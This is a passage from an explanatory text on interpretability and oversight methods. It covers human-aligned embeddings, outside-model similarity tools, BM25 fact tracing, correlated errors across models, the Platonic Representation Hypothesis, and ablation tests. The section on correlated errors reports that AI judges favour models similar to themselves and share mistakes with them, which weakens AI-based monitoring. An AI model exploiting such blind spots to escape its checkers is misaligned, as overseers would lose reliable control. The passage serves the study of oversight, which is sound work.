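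Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, asked 5,572 people to choose which two of eight images were most like a ninth, covering 50,000 images in total. More complex networks that did better on standard classification tests did not match these judgements better. Roads and Love also point out that people's similarity judgements change with context. For example, a beer bottle is like a cigarette if we are thinking about age limits, but like a soda if we are thinking about drinks.

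### Building human similarity into the model

If people's judgements shape the representation that the model itself uses, the neighbours can be convincing without being mere persuasion. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two goals at once. One was to predict the correct class. The other used triplets, in which people had judged that image x⁺ was closer to image x than x⁻ was. Each triplet added

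max(d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + 1, 0)

to the loss, where d is the distance between representations. This is zero only if x⁺ is closer than x⁻ by at least 1.

To test the result, the researchers showed people the nearest training image from each class, without the network's prediction. On chest X-rays, people without medical training identified pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with the nearest images from an ordinary network.

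One of their simulations shows why such gains need careful interpretation. The species of an imaginary insect depended only on its head and body size, but a simulated person compared only tail length and texture, which were irrelevant. When shown the nearest insect from each species, this person was right 76% of the time. When Liu and colleagues instead showed the nearest insect of the predicted species and the farthest insect of the other, the person was right every time, though still comparing only irrelevant features. The classifier made no mistakes in this experiment, so following it gave a perfect score. If it had been wrong, the same choice of examples would probably have led the person to the wrong answer.

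Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a small set of human judgements to adjust large vision models:

1. They transformed one model's representations to match people's choices of the odd one out among three images. This model became the teacher.
2. They used the teacher to generate choices for a much larger collection of images.
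3. They fine-tuned other models to match the teacher's choices.

Before this training, one model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, lizards were closer to other animals. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the models matched people's majority choice 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% of the time afterwards. Guessing would match it 33% of the time. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

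The neighbours explain the adjusted model rather than the original, much as those in Su and colleagues' system explain only the system with the replaced output layer. They are also limited by what people can perceive. Participants who could not see JPEG compression would have no reason to judge two photographs less alike because of it, so their judgements would not train a model to distinguish compressed from uncompressed photographs. Adjusting a model to match those judgements could help remove the flaw, but a search by human similarity would not expose it in a model that still had it.

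### Using another model's embedding

Collecting human judgements is slow, so an overseer might use another model's representation instead. A common choice for images is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such an embedding to find groups of errors. It looks for images that are close together in the outside embedding and have similar correct labels and similar predictions from the model under test. It then finds words whose embeddings are close to each group. For the arthritis network, one group might be images that contain a tag and show healthy knees the network called arthritic. The network made these errors, so the group reveals something about it even though another model supplied the measure of similarity. But someone has to supply the correct diagnoses, and Domino can group the errors by the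 tag only if the outside embedding represents the tag.

SemanticLens (Dreyer et al., 2025) applies an outside model's embedding to the parts of the model under test. For each neuron or other component, it collects the image patches that activate the component most and places them in the embedding. An overseer can then search for components that respond to "hospital tag", or for components that match nothing a doctor would use. The model under test determines which patches are collected, and the outside model determines what they seem to have in common. This is similar to labelling a feature from its top examples, and the label can be wrong for the same reasons.

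### Counting shared words

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, is one of the simplest outside measures for text and uses no neural network. It scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. For the query "Paris is the capital of France", sharing "Paris" raises the score far more than sharing "the".

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) compared how well BM25, gradient similarity and activation similarity find the training sentences that state a fact the model has learned. BM25 was more precise than the other two, although it does not use the model.

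Stating a fact is not the same as teaching it to the model, so this result may not favour the outside measure as much as it seems to. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared BM25 with an improved gradient method called TrackStar on both. BM25 was still better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. An overseer needs passages that state the fact to check whether an answer is true, and passages that affected the prediction to learn why the model gave it.

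BM25 also makes mistakes. In *FASTTRACK* (2024), one query stated that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month. One of BM25's top results shared most of the words but put the figure at 95 million. BM25 did much worse on paraphrased queries. TracIn also missed sentences that supported the fact but had a different question-and-answer format.

More recent results do not settle which approach is better. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, keyword search beat influence functions on reflexive pronouns, but in Schoenegger and Roth's, word overlap often matched little more than templates. A language-model judge, also an outside measure, did best on the harmful financial advice that Rosser and Lee planted, probably because such advice is easy to recognise from the text.

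### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is useful as a check only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

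*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since any large test has a few questions with a wrong answer key, and the models that agree on those may be right.

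Shared mistakes matter when one model judges another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

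Those models are now old, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the obvious remedy in November 2026, which is to pick a checker from a different model family. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

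The first term is the overlap we would expect from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Across 15 open-weight models, choosing a checker from another family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models accept 20% of false claims, that lowers the share both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts 15% of false claims gives almost the same result, 8.1%. In the real data, switching families had a small and inconsistent effect. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

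Probing the models' activations did not make their errors more independent either. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. The probes did lower the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate than the written answers.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no correct answers. They ask both models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Two networks that relied on the hospital tag would also pass if they classified the tagged patient as arthritic and not healthy.

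### Are models converging on the same similarities?

Models may share mistakes because they are coming to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that larger and better models converge on a shared representation of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. If this were fully true, the model being checked and the model used to check it would have nearly the same neighbours.

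For part of their evidence, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images, found the ten nearest neighbours of each image in a vision model and of its caption in a language model, and counted how many matched. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with larger collections. The overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% with 15 million.

In a small collection, both models may choose the same picture of a car because there is no better match. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that language models that scored higher on tests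 of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched vision models better.

Other retests have reached different conclusions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise because models are wider or have more layers to compare. They shuffled the pairs to estimate how high the scores would be by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but significant agreement about neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand still measures only broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such disagreements arise because the hypothesis is that models agree in a very strong sense, while overlap between neighbours is a weak form of agreement.

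A high similarity score may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random parameters scored 0.86 on a common measure of similarity, compared with 0.61 for trained ones. However, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that vision and language models agree on subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

An overseer is more likely to check a model against another of the same kind. In the large collections, two language models or two vision models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. A second model would therefore return many of the same neighbours as the first, but enough different ones to make the comparison worthwhile.

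How well agreement between models supports a shared concept depends on whether they would still agree if the concept were spurious. Two networks trained on the same X-rays would both tend to use the hospital tag, so we should expect them to agree whether or not the tag is a good sign of disease. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that the Platonic hypothesis could lead us to mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. A network trained on X-rays from a hospital without tags is a better check because it could not have learned to link the tag with arthritis. If it also places two patients close together, the reason is probably something else, such as diseased joints or another signal that both hospitals share. A second model's training data therefore matters more than who made the model. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet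 text, so it is hard to find one trained on a truly separate source.

### Changing something to see what happens

Another way out of the circle is to test an explanation with an experiment. If the arthritis network relies on the tag, removing the tag should change its diagnosis. Similarities may have suggested the explanation, but they do not determine the result, so the explanation can fail the test.

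The table shows four versions of the tagged healthy patient. The network reports arthritis when the two numbers add up to more than 2.

| Change | Representation | Sum | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.1) | 3.1 | Arthritis |
| Erase the tag from the image | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | Healthy |
| Erase every sign of disease from the image | (3, 0) | 3.0 | Arthritis |
| Remove the direction (3, 0.8) from the representation | (0.17, −0.65) | −0.48 | Healthy |

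The two changes to the image show that the diagnosis depends on the tag and not on the joint. To make them, the overseer has to suspect the tag and be able to erase it without altering anything else. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because other parts of the image may also reveal the hospital, as they did in Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays.

The last row is an example of ablation, which means removing a concept from the activations. The direction (3, 0.8) leads from the untagged healthy patient to the tagged arthritic one, so an overseer might label it "arthritis". Removing it changes the diagnosis, which shows that the direction matters but not that the label is correct. Most of the direction's length comes from the tag, and the overseer would need images in which the tag and the disease occur separately to discover this. The removal also produces a negative amount of disease,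 which no real patient could have, so the network's response may not reflect how it normally works.

Interventions can also test whether two models share a concept. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) took the direction for a word in a text-only language model and rotated it to fit a model that also processes images. Adding the rotated direction to part of an image's representation changed which object the second model reported there, but not elsewhere in the image. This is stronger evidence of a shared concept than overlapping neighbours, because the direction changes what the second model does, but it does not show that both models apply the concept correctly.

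Retraining a model tests where a flaw came from. A hospital could add tagged images of healthy patients to the training set, train the network again, and see whether it still diagnoses arthritis from the tag. The hospital would need access to the training data, a record of which images have tags, and new test patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. An overseer who removes examples instead also needs to compare the result with removing examples at random, as Rosser and Lee did.

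All three kinds of experiment can show that a model depends on a feature, but not whether it should. In a better network, erasing the signs of a worn joint would change the diagnosis, just as erasing the tag does here. The two results would look the same, and only someone who knows about arthritis could tell that depending on the tag is a flaw and depending on the worn joint is not.
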